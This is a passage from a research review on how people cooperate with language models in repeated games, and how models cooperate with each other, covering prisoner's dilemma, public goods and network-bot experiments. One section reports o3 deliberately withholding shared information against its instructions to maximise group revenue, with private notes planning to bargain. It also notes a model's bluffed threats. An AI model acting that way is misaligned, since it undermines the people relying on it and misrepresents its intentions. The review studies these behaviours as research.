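Unlike Tibor and S#, which relied on set phrases, a language model can discuss the game in ordinary language and answer questions about its plans. Anwar and Georgalos ran the fullest test of whether this helps. They had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person.

### One conversation before the game

The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0 points, and each game continued after every round with probability 0.8. These conditions favour cooperation. Grim trigger needs a continuation probability of only 0.35, and at 0.8 it is worth playing once the partner seems about 27% likely to play it too. People who played against GPT-5.2 knew what it was. It began each game with no memory of the earlier ones, like a new partner.

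One group could not chat with the model. Another chatted for up to three minutes before the first round of each game, and a third for up to two minutes before every round. People in the fourth group played each other and chatted before every round. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Partner | Chat | People | First rounds | All rounds | All rounds of the last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
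| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 58% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 72 | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Person | Before every round | 54 | 83% | 76% | 80% |

A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and chatting before every round added less than one more.

These figures count only the person's own moves. When the players chatted every round, mutual cooperation, which also depends on the partner, occurred in 83.2% of rounds with the model and 69.0% with a person. This gap is wider (14 points instead of 8) because GPT-5.2 was the more reliable partner and hardly ever defected against someone who was cooperating. By subtraction, people cooperated while their partner defected in about 1.5% of rounds with the model and about 7% with another person. The 8-point difference in people's own cooperation narrowly missed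 statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people were more willing to cooperate with the model than with each other.

The results from the group without chat suggest that a clear rule is not enough. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and then mostly copied the person's last move. Steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner was worth 150 points per game on average, or £12, while defecting throughout was worth 105 points, or £8.40. People still defected in about half of all rounds, and seven games of practice helped only a little. Cooperation broke down in 64% of their games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those. With chat, it broke down in 27% to 32% of games.

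### Estimating strategies from moves

A cooperation rate doesn't reveal a person's strategy, because always cooperate and tit-for-tat look the same until the partner defects. Anwar and Georgalos used strategy frequency estimation, a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. It starts with a list of candidate strategies, in this case the five basic ones plus a rule that punishes a defection for two rounds. It assumes that each person follows one of them but makes the opposite move by mistake with probability e. If a strategy correctly predicts m of a person's n moves, the probability of those moves under that strategy is

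(1 − e)ᵐ × eⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Suppose the partner plays C C D C C, the person plays C C C D C, and e is 0.1. Tit-for-tat predicts all five of the person's moves, so the probability of those moves under tit-for-tat is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Always cooperate, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and the two-round punishment each get one move wrong, which gives 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. Always defect gets four wrong, which gives about 0.0001. If all six strategies were equally common, the chance that this person was playing tit-for-tat would be 69%.

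The method estimates the share of the group using each strategy rather than assigning each person to one. For each person, it averages the six probabilities, weighting each by the assumed share for that strategy. It then searches for the shares and the error rate that make everyone's moves, taken together, most likely.

| Player | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift | Two-round punishment |
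|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with GPT-5.2, no chat | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| People with GPT-5.2, one chat | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% | 12% | 8% |
| People with GPT-5.2, chat every round | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| People with people, chat every round | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% | 8% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 0% | 0% | 90% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat | 0% | 5% | 47% | 43% | 0% | 5% |
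| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 0% | 23% | 64% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

When people chatted before every round, their most common strategy was always cooperate with the model and tit-for-tat with a person. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The evidence for unconditional cooperation with an AI is weaker. The 40-point difference in tit-for-tat is clearly significant, but the 25-point difference in always cooperate is not clearly significant, with a margin of error that runs from about zero to 52 points. People who chatted only once mostly looked like grim trigger players, who stop cooperating permanently after a single defection.

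The data are also weak evidence of what people would have done if the model had defected. Until someone defects, every strategy on the list except always defect predicts the same move, so only rounds after a defection help to tell them apart. Those made up 47% of rounds in the group without chat but only 16% in the two groups that chatted with the model. The differences between the model's own three rows are also doubtful, because GPT-5.2 was responding to people who behaved very differently in the three groups. Anwar and Georgalos treat the estimates as a description of its moves and don't infer that it changed its strategy.

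### Simple play, stated in advance

Anwar and Georgalos coded the conversations and found that the model stated a rule for the rest of the game in 98% of the chats held before the first round. The rule was tit-for-tat in about half of those chats. In these opening chats, people stated a rule 21% of the time when talking to the model and 3% of the time when talking to each other. People talking to each other sent messages with a median length of two words and never mentioned what they would do after a defection.

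The model also did what it said it would. After a single chat, 96% of the moves made after a tit-for-tat rule was stated were consistent with that rule, and nearly all of those statements came from the model. GPT-5.2 may therefore have succeeded as a partner because its play was simple and predictable, and its conversational skill may have mattered mainly for communicating the rule. That would explain why more chat didn't help, since a person who knows the rule and sees the model follow it has little left to discuss. When people play each other, they have more breakdowns in cooperation to repair. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), with the same payoffs but unreliable information about the partner's moves, chatting every round produced 11 points more cooperation than chatting once.

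As with S#, there was no comparison with a tit-for-tat program that announced its rule. Such a program might do worse, because about a third of people's contributions before the game included a question about strategy, which a stock sentence couldn't answer.

The model's play was also somewhat less rigid than its announcements. In the games with chat every round, players threatened punishment in 108 cases right after their partner defected, but then defected in only half of them. The model made nearly all of these threats. Anwar and Georgalos describe threats as largely bluff, though some may have been warnings about the next defection. Forgiving half the time was not reckless, because by the reasoning used earlier for generous tit-for-tat, a player with these payoffs can forgive up to about 56% of defections before constant defection becomes the partner's better reply.

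The experiment's largest problem is that it took place in two laboratories. The groups that chatted with the model played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Comparing the chat groups with either of the other groups therefore also means comparing students in Lancaster with students in Birmingham. Differences between the students could explain a gap of 8 points but are unlikely to explain one of 35.

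The Birmingham pairs may also be a low standard. They cooperated in 76% of rounds, while Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated in 90%, even though unreliable information made their task harder. The March 2026 version of the paper used Dvorak and Fehrler's data as its human benchmark and reached a less favourable conclusion. Cooperation with the model levelled off at about 82%, while people playing each other approached full cooperation.

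The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether conversation helps more with a model than with a person, or whether there was a machine penalty for conversation to remove. It used only one model with one set of instructions.

### Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had 195 people play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of battle of the sexes with GPT-4, without chat. They told participants that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent. Some participants played GPT-4 as it was, while others played a version prompted in each round to predict the person's move before choosing its own.

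The idea came from two failings that GPT-4 had shown against simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a program defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the program cooperated from then on. In battle of the sexes, where the players earn 10 and 7 points if they choose the same option and nothing if they don't, it kept choosing its favourite option even when its partner was taking turns. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict that partner's moves, it got the pattern right from the fifth round on, but it didn't act on those predictions. When they prompted it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it started taking turns.

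People coordinated more often with the prompted version in battle of the sexes and scored higher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly and people's scores did not change significantly. Similarly, predicting a partner helped Devaine and colleagues' simulated agents in battle of the sexes but never led them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

People were also more likely to think that the prompted version was human. This belief could therefore explain some of the improvement, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the change in the model's moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) applies the same kind of prompt to newer models, including GPT-4.1, in rock-paper-scissors and another competitive game. The people and models play against algorithms rather than each other, so the study doesn't test whether people cooperate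 more with a model that predicts their move before choosing its own.

### The same model under three names

*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the description of the opponent. Thirty students and other young adults in Guangzhou played 50 rounds with each of three opponents, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The experimenters described one opponent as a person, one as a program following rules written by experts, and one as a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

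People cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the acknowledged language model. The rate with the supposed human was significantly higher than the other two, although the difference came mainly from the 15 men in the sample. Believing that a machine was a language model instead of a rule-based program did not make people cooperate more overall, but the sample was small, and the data are compatible with a true difference of 5 points in either direction.

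People saw the two machines differently, although both were copies of the same system. Asked to choose between them, 60% called the one presented as a rule-based program more reliable, 63% said they had been keener to outscore the one presented as a language model, and 87% said they had rewarded or punished the supposed language model more. A reputation for sophistication can apparently make people see a machine as more worth influencing and more of a rival.

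Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025), in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models*, found a larger gap in cooperation between human and machine partners. In their first experiment, 100 people played 30 rounds with a human, a conventional bot and a GPT model. In the second, 192 people played a single round with a human or a model, and half of them could communicate first. Cooperation with the models was high, but about 10 to 15 points lower than with humans. Communication increased cooperation with both kinds of partner by about the same amount.

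This seems to conflict with the results from Lancaster and Birmingham, where people who could chat cooperated no less with GPT-5.2 than with each other. The length of the game may explain the difference. In a single round, a player who breaks a promise to cooperate faces no retaliation in later rounds. When another round is likely, the model can say how it will respond to a defection, and the person has a reason to take that into account. But the experiments also differed in their models and participants, and no one has tested this explanation by varying only the length of the game.

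Some other evidence also suggests that people pay attention to whether a partner keeps its word. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), an experiment published before ChatGPT, about 60% to 80% of participants proposed cooperation, committed to it and then cooperated when their partner consistently did the same, whether that partner was a human or a "communicative AI". Participants were less willing to commit and cooperate with uncooperative partners, including human ones.

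Other researchers report that people still cooperate less when they know they face an AI. Anwar and Georgalos cite several papers with this finding, including *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). They also cite work by Orland, Takemoto and Külpmann (2026) on repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a language model.

### Fair, selfish and cooperative models

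A designer can also change what a model aims for. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people for one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with chat. They gave the same kind of model one of three characters. The cooperative character was meant to help the other player, the selfish one to consider only its own payoff, and the fair one to consider both players' payoffs but put its own slightly first. In half of the eight conditions, people knew whether their partner was a human or a machine.

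People who knew whether their partner was a person or a model cooperated about as much with the fair model as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative model, and even less with the selfish one. Promises alone can't explain these differences, because all three models declared an intention to cooperate in more than 99% of conversations, compared with 83% for people. But the cooperative model kept its promises, the selfish one usually broke them, and the fair one occasionally broke them, mostly to avoid an unequal result or a risk.

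The low cooperation with the helpful model fits the earlier finding that people exploit machines they expect to be kind. Participants liked and trusted this model more than they did humans, but thought it less intelligent. When asked to guess, they were split on whether other participants had returned its cooperation or taken advantage of it. Most expected others to cooperate with the fair model.

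Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated more with models that broke a few promises than with those that broke none. This doesn't show that breaking promises increases cooperation, because the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking by itself, and the instructions that produced it also changed what the model wrote. People may have been responding to a partner that openly stood up for its own interests. In a repeated game, a player using tit-for-tat can do this honestly by announcing that it will retaliate and then retaliating. That isn't possible in a one-shot game, so a model's character may matter less when the same players meet again.

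### Weaker and stronger models

None of these experiments pairs people with a weaker and a stronger language model in the same game. That comparison would show most directly whether people cooperate more with a more capable model. The existing results can't replace that comparison because the experiments differ in other ways. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 both played the prisoner's dilemma with people, but the payoffs were different, one experiment used games of fixed length and the other used games of uncertain length, and only GPT-5.2 could chat.

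Akata and colleagues come closest to a proper test of sophistication, because they changed how one model reasoned and kept the rest of the game the same. The gain in the prisoner's dilemma was small. Niszczota and colleagues had the same people play a conventional bot and a GPT model, but these partners can differ in their moves as well as their abilities. A proper test would need to record how each model played, since a stronger model might do better simply by following a more forgiving rule, which a weaker model or a short program could also follow.

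## Whether stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative

More capable language models may be worse partners. Several research teams have reported results of this kind from games where models play each other or scripted opponents. They have variously blamed reasoning, general capability, and long memory.

### Reasoning and free-riding

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares such models with ordinary ones in games played only once. In its public goods game, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them in a pool, which doubles before the players split it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them. Yet everyone finishes with 200 points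 if all contribute and 100 if nobody does. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives double.

The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials, first without reasoning and then with it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
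| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with, and Claude's cooperation barely changed. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses the same model with thinking off and on, while the other pairs are separate models that may differ in other ways.

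Li and Shirado also made a single model reason more. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first. In one five-step trial, the model's last step was to ensure self-interest, although it had not been instructed to maximise its own points.

Defecting in a one-shot game is the textbook answer for a selfish player, but it is less obviously right if the group will play again. A lone free-rider gets 250 points instead of 200, but only 100 in each later round if the others respond by no longer contributing. By the same reasoning as for grim trigger, contributing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three. The instructions said only that future interaction was uncertain.

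Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned far less than groups of four GPT-4o models. Full cooperation would have added 4,000 points to a group's holdings. GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points and o1 groups averaged 740. These figures appear to count only what the pool added. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%, and the group's cooperation rate ended below 50%. The o1 models earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups earned less the more o1 models they contained.

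Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar split in a longer game. Between January and March 2025, they had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, each copy could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pool that grew by a factor of 1.6, and could join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. The study counted a contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

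| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
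| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But o3-mini, the only model tested at several levels of reasoning effort, contributed more as the effort increased. This is weak evidence in the other direction because the high-effort version played only one game, as did o1-preview. All of the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so other companies' reasoning models may behave differently.

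A careful calculation of payoffs doesn't fully explain the free-riding either. When the researchers raised the pool's growth factor from 1.6 to 2.5, a contributor in a group of seven got back about 0.36 tokens for each token contributed, instead of 0.23. Contributors now lost less on each token, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46%. Each of these variations was a single game.

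Switching reasoning on has almost no effect on cooperation in somewhat later models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested two models from 2025 with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time in one setting and 39.8% in the other, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it.

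### Games in which cooperation pays

If reasoning makes a model follow its payoffs more closely, it should reduce cooperation only where defection increases those payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. The partner also had a stated reputation and a face that reacted to each result. The older models were Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the newer ones, which can all reason at length, were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2.

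The newer models were not less cooperative overall. They cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, while GPT-4o had cooperated in 43% and Claude 3.5 in 57%. They cooperated far more often with generous partners (91%) than with extortionate ones (18%). In the earlier study, the cooperation rate with generous partners was 74%, but that average appears to include a human comparison group.

The researchers also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match a partner who defected. The newer models, which reasoned better, always cooperated.

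Payoffs don't fully explain what the newer models did. These models mostly refused to give in to a fixed extortionate strategy, as Hilbe and colleagues' volunteers had, even though giving in earns more over a long game. The models' written explanations often mentioned tit-for-tat. Reasoning may therefore have made them better at reciprocating rather than at maximising their payoffs. de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of models also differ in size and training. The newer models still did better in the harmony game when the researchers reduced their thinking time, so reasoning during the game was probably not the only cause.

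The models differed most when they knew the game was about to end. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if it had a bad one.

Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows why defecting in the last round differs from being generally uncooperative. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 14 points, one who always cooperates earns 30, and one who defects only in the last round earns 32. Across Affonso's cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro came close to defecting only in the last round. It cooperated 87% of the time in round one, more than 54% of the time in each round through round nine, and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. A player who reasons strictly backwards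 from a known last round will always defect, but against tit-for-tat this earns less than half as much as cooperating until near the end.

### Capability when helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation in a setting that, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, gave a selfish player no reason to defect. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue. A program that always asked, shared and submitted without delay completed 204 tasks.

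Low output could mean that agents withheld information or that they failed to ask for it. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When requests were automatic, an agent only had to answer them and submit finished tasks, so a shortfall suggested that it was unwilling to share. When answers were automatic, an agent only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks, so a shortfall suggested incompetence. The table shows output as a share of the 204 tasks for six of the eight models, all released in 2025.

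| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

By this test, o3 could do the work but did not share information, while GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both. o3's private notes support the conclusion that it chose not to share. About 39% of them contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain, while none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Paying agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to about 100.

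The test is less convincing for o3-mini. In the ordinary game, it sent truthful answers to about 95% of requests, and its output fell by two thirds when requests became automatic. Automatic requests go to every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, which may give an agent far more messages to handle. Some of the shortfall could come from the agent failing to cope with them.

The results show no clear relation between capability and cooperation. o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, another strong reasoning model, did best. The correlation between output and a standard capability rating was 0.16, but with only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

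### Longer memory

A language model "remembers" earlier rounds when its prompt includes a record of them. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of this record from 0 to 80 rounds. Copies of seven open models, all from 2025 or earlier, played four games for up to 500 rounds. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99% and included instructions to aim for long-term rewards and to reason before choosing. The table gives cooperation rates for some combinations.

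| Game and model | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B | 82% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 85% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, other five models | 3–54% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Public goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
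| Trust game, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 51% | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Trust game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 98% | 92% | 99% | 98% |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing the "memory curse". This count includes some small declines, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 38% to 35% in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly however long the record was, and only GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed. Cooperation was usually lower with no record than with a long one.

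The contents of the record appear to matter more than its length. When the researchers kept the record at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered in all five models. An early defection can stay in an 80-round record long after it would have dropped out of a two-round one, so short memory works as a crude form of forgiveness. This doesn't conflict with the mathematical results on long memory, which concern the strategies that memory makes possible, not how well a given player uses it.

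Reasoning sometimes made models less cooperative. In the trust game, with a record of 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason and 100% of the time when it answered directly. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B earned more with reasoning at most record lengths. When it answered directly, it earned only the payoff for no cooperation, except when it had a record of three rounds.

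Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of long-term reasoning, all from the public goods game. After training, its cooperation in the trust game with an 80-round record rose from 35% to 100%. They conclude that forward-looking reasoning protects against the curse. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not the moves that followed, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

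### Differences between companies

Affonso compared 25 models from seven companies in 38 games, far more models than the other comparisons covered. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but in games that test cooperation, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability.

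Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 39% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% in GPT-5 Mini. But it rose across Google's "Flash" models, from 8% in version 2.0 to 28% in version 2.5 and 57% in version 3. If greater capability generally made models less cooperative, cooperation should have fallen in both series. Affonso attributes the differences to how each company trains its models, which is plausible, but the study didn't vary training.

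The exact size of the company effect is uncertain. Nine of the largest models played only scripted strategies, once per condition, while the other 16 also played one another. Anthropic's four highly cooperative models were among the nine, and its two Haiku models, which cooperated about 40% of the time, were among the 16. Differences in opponents could explain some of the 30-point gap between Anthropic's two sets of models. The Mini and Flash models all faced the same mix of opponents, so their opposite trends are more reliable.

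A reciprocating model's overall cooperation rate also depends heavily on how cooperative its opponents are. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated, but only 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, cooperating 2% and 1% of the time in the same situations.

### Why equilibrium need not mean cooperation

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is more optimistic about reasoning. Kang's agents start with beliefs about their partners' possible strategies, update them after every round, and learn to play the best reply. If those beliefs give some weight to the partner's true strategy, and the possible strategies can be told apart from play, the agents' predictions become accurate and their play eventually comes close to an equilibrium for the rest of the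 game.

This result is about stability. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Kang treats which equilibrium the agents reach as a separate question.

Two agents that reason well can easily end up in mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8, grim trigger is a better choice than always defecting only if an agent thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that its partner will play grim trigger too. If each agent puts that chance at 10%, both defect, and each takes the other's defection as proof that it was right to be pessimistic. If both had started at 20%, the same reasoning would have led them to cooperate from the first round.

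Actual models may not meet Kang's conditions, at least in short games. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a shared-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. If every player contributes an equal share of 20, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is better for the group only if p is above one half.

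Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and the contribution was lost. Several correctly identified the better strategy when the researchers asked them separately, but kept contributing the same amount. None consistently chose the best reply to scripted partners. Groups of identical models can therefore look cooperative without responding to incentives or to each other.

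### From games between models to games with people

No people played in these games. Any human figures used for comparison came from earlier experiments in which people played each other or scripted partners. When two copies of a model play each other, both players also have the same habits. If the model tends to keep retaliating after a defection, both players will tend to do so, whereas a person might accept one retaliation and restore cooperation.

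Affonso's findings are most likely to apply to games with people when the model defects whatever its partner does. If GPT-5 Nano played people as it played its opponents in Affonso's games, even the most cooperative person would get almost no cooperation in return, and most people would presumably stop cooperating. With a reciprocating model such as Claude Opus 4.6, the outcome would depend largely on how the person played.

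A model that cooperates more doesn't necessarily get more cooperation from people. In Karpus and colleagues' experiments, people exploited the machines they expected to be kind, and Wang and colleagues' helpful model got less cooperation than their fair one. A model that contributes whatever others do, as most of those in Huynh and colleagues' game did, might be treated the same way. One that reasons enough to retaliate could get more cooperation from people even if it cooperates less often.

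Instructions also affect cooperation, and they differed between studies. Li and Shirado gave their models no goal, Liu and colleagues asked for long-term rewards, and Yadav and colleagues asked for the group's success. In Huynh and colleagues' game, removing words such as "must" and "disaster" made little difference, but telling models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions when there was no risk. A company that deploys a model writes its own instructions, so these experiments are only a rough guide to how the model would behave with customers.

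The setting can greatly affect whether a model cooperates. GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round when it played a generous scripted partner and knew which round was last. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment with people, where another round was always possible and most players could talk, it hardly ever defected against someone who was cooperating.

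## Simple bots in groups and populations

Nearly all the machines described so far interacted with one partner at a time and could influence that person only through their own moves and messages. In a group, a bot can also affect how people treat one another. It can change who interacts with whom, and it can set an example that others copy. Experiments with people support the first effect, while support for the second comes mainly from mathematical models.

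### Bots that change who is connected to whom

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed 1,024 online workers in 64 groups of 16. Each person started with links to about four others, called neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, a player either cooperated with all their neighbours, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each one 10 cents, or defected against all of them. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done. In 5% of all pairs, one player was then told whether the other had just cooperated and could break the link between them, or form one if none existed.

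In most conditions the researchers added 16 bots, each linked to a different person. Some bots only played the game, either always cooperating or using tit-for-tat. Others always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour extra chances to change links with other people. The researchers tested three kinds of offer. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| What the bots offered | First round | Last round |
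|---|---|---|
| No bots in the group | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A chance to make or break a link with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link with someone who had just cooperated | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a neighbour who had just defected | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Offering players the chance to cut ties with defectors raised cooperation by 19 percentage points, in a game where cooperation usually falls. Once defectors lost their links, cooperators clustered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors, which happened in no other condition. For example, a cooperator with five cooperating neighbours earns 25 cents per round, while a defector with only two cooperating neighbours earns 20 cents. Introducing players to cooperators had the opposite effect because it also gave defectors new people to exploit.

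Much of the benefit came from giving people more chances to change partners, whoever those partners were. Cooperation fell by 29 points without bots but stayed level when bots made random offers. Aiming the offers at defectors added about 18 more points.

The bots that only played the game hardly slowed the decline in cooperation. In the researchers' statistical model, a person's odds of cooperating fell by about 13% per round without bots, 12% with tit-for-tat bots and 11% with bots that always cooperated. With offers to drop defectors, the odds rose by 9% per round.

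However, this is a weak test of tit-for-tat. A person with five human neighbours and one bot saves 30 cents by defecting, and a tit-for-tat bot can respond only by withholding 10 cents in the next round. This retaliation was too small to make defection unprofitable because the bot controlled only one of the person's several links, whereas in a two-player game a tit-for-tat player controls everything the other player receives.

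### A single bot, and bots that people could identify

In a second experiment, each of eight groups had a single bot with five links, about as many as a person had. The bot dropped any neighbour who had just defected and linked itself to a cooperator instead. If a neighbour had cooperated but was linked to a defector, the bot suggested breaking that link. If all of that neighbour's neighbours had cooperated, the bot suggested a new link with another cooperator.

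Cooperation developed significantly better in these groups than in groups without a bot. In later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were introductions to cooperators, which had damaged cooperation in the first experiment. Introductions apparently help once a person has no defectors among their neighbours.

In eight other groups, the researchers told people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots. Offers to drop defectors still worked, even though people often cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine. Here, players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't defect against a bot while cooperating with everyone else. The bots' suggestions were also about links between people, who benefited most.

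### Simple code and the designer's insight

Shirado and Christakis conclude that agents designed for the social good "might not need to be extremely sophisticated". This is true of the code, since each bot's rule takes only a few lines. But the bots that raised cooperation to 79.4% were about as simple as those that left it at 31.7%. They differed in whom they offered to connect or separate. The researchers had to run the experiment to find out which offer worked, and they then used the results to design the single bot.

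The bots therefore followed a plan that people had worked out. A machine without such a plan might need to learn from experience or reason about networks to find one. Unlike the players, the bots could also create extra opportunities for others to change their links. Their success is good evidence that a simple program with this power can help a group, but it provides little evidence about whether the program could adapt to a different game.

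In an earlier experiment, reported in *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from a solution and nobody has a reason to defect. Bots that made slightly random moves from central positions sped up the median solution time by 55.6%. The bots needed no intelligence to move at random, but their success also depended on how much randomness the designers added and where they placed the bots.

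### When people copy successful players

In evolutionary models of mixed populations, simulated people change their behaviour by copying others, and bots never change. From time to time, a person compares earnings with another player, chosen at random, and copies that player's move with probability

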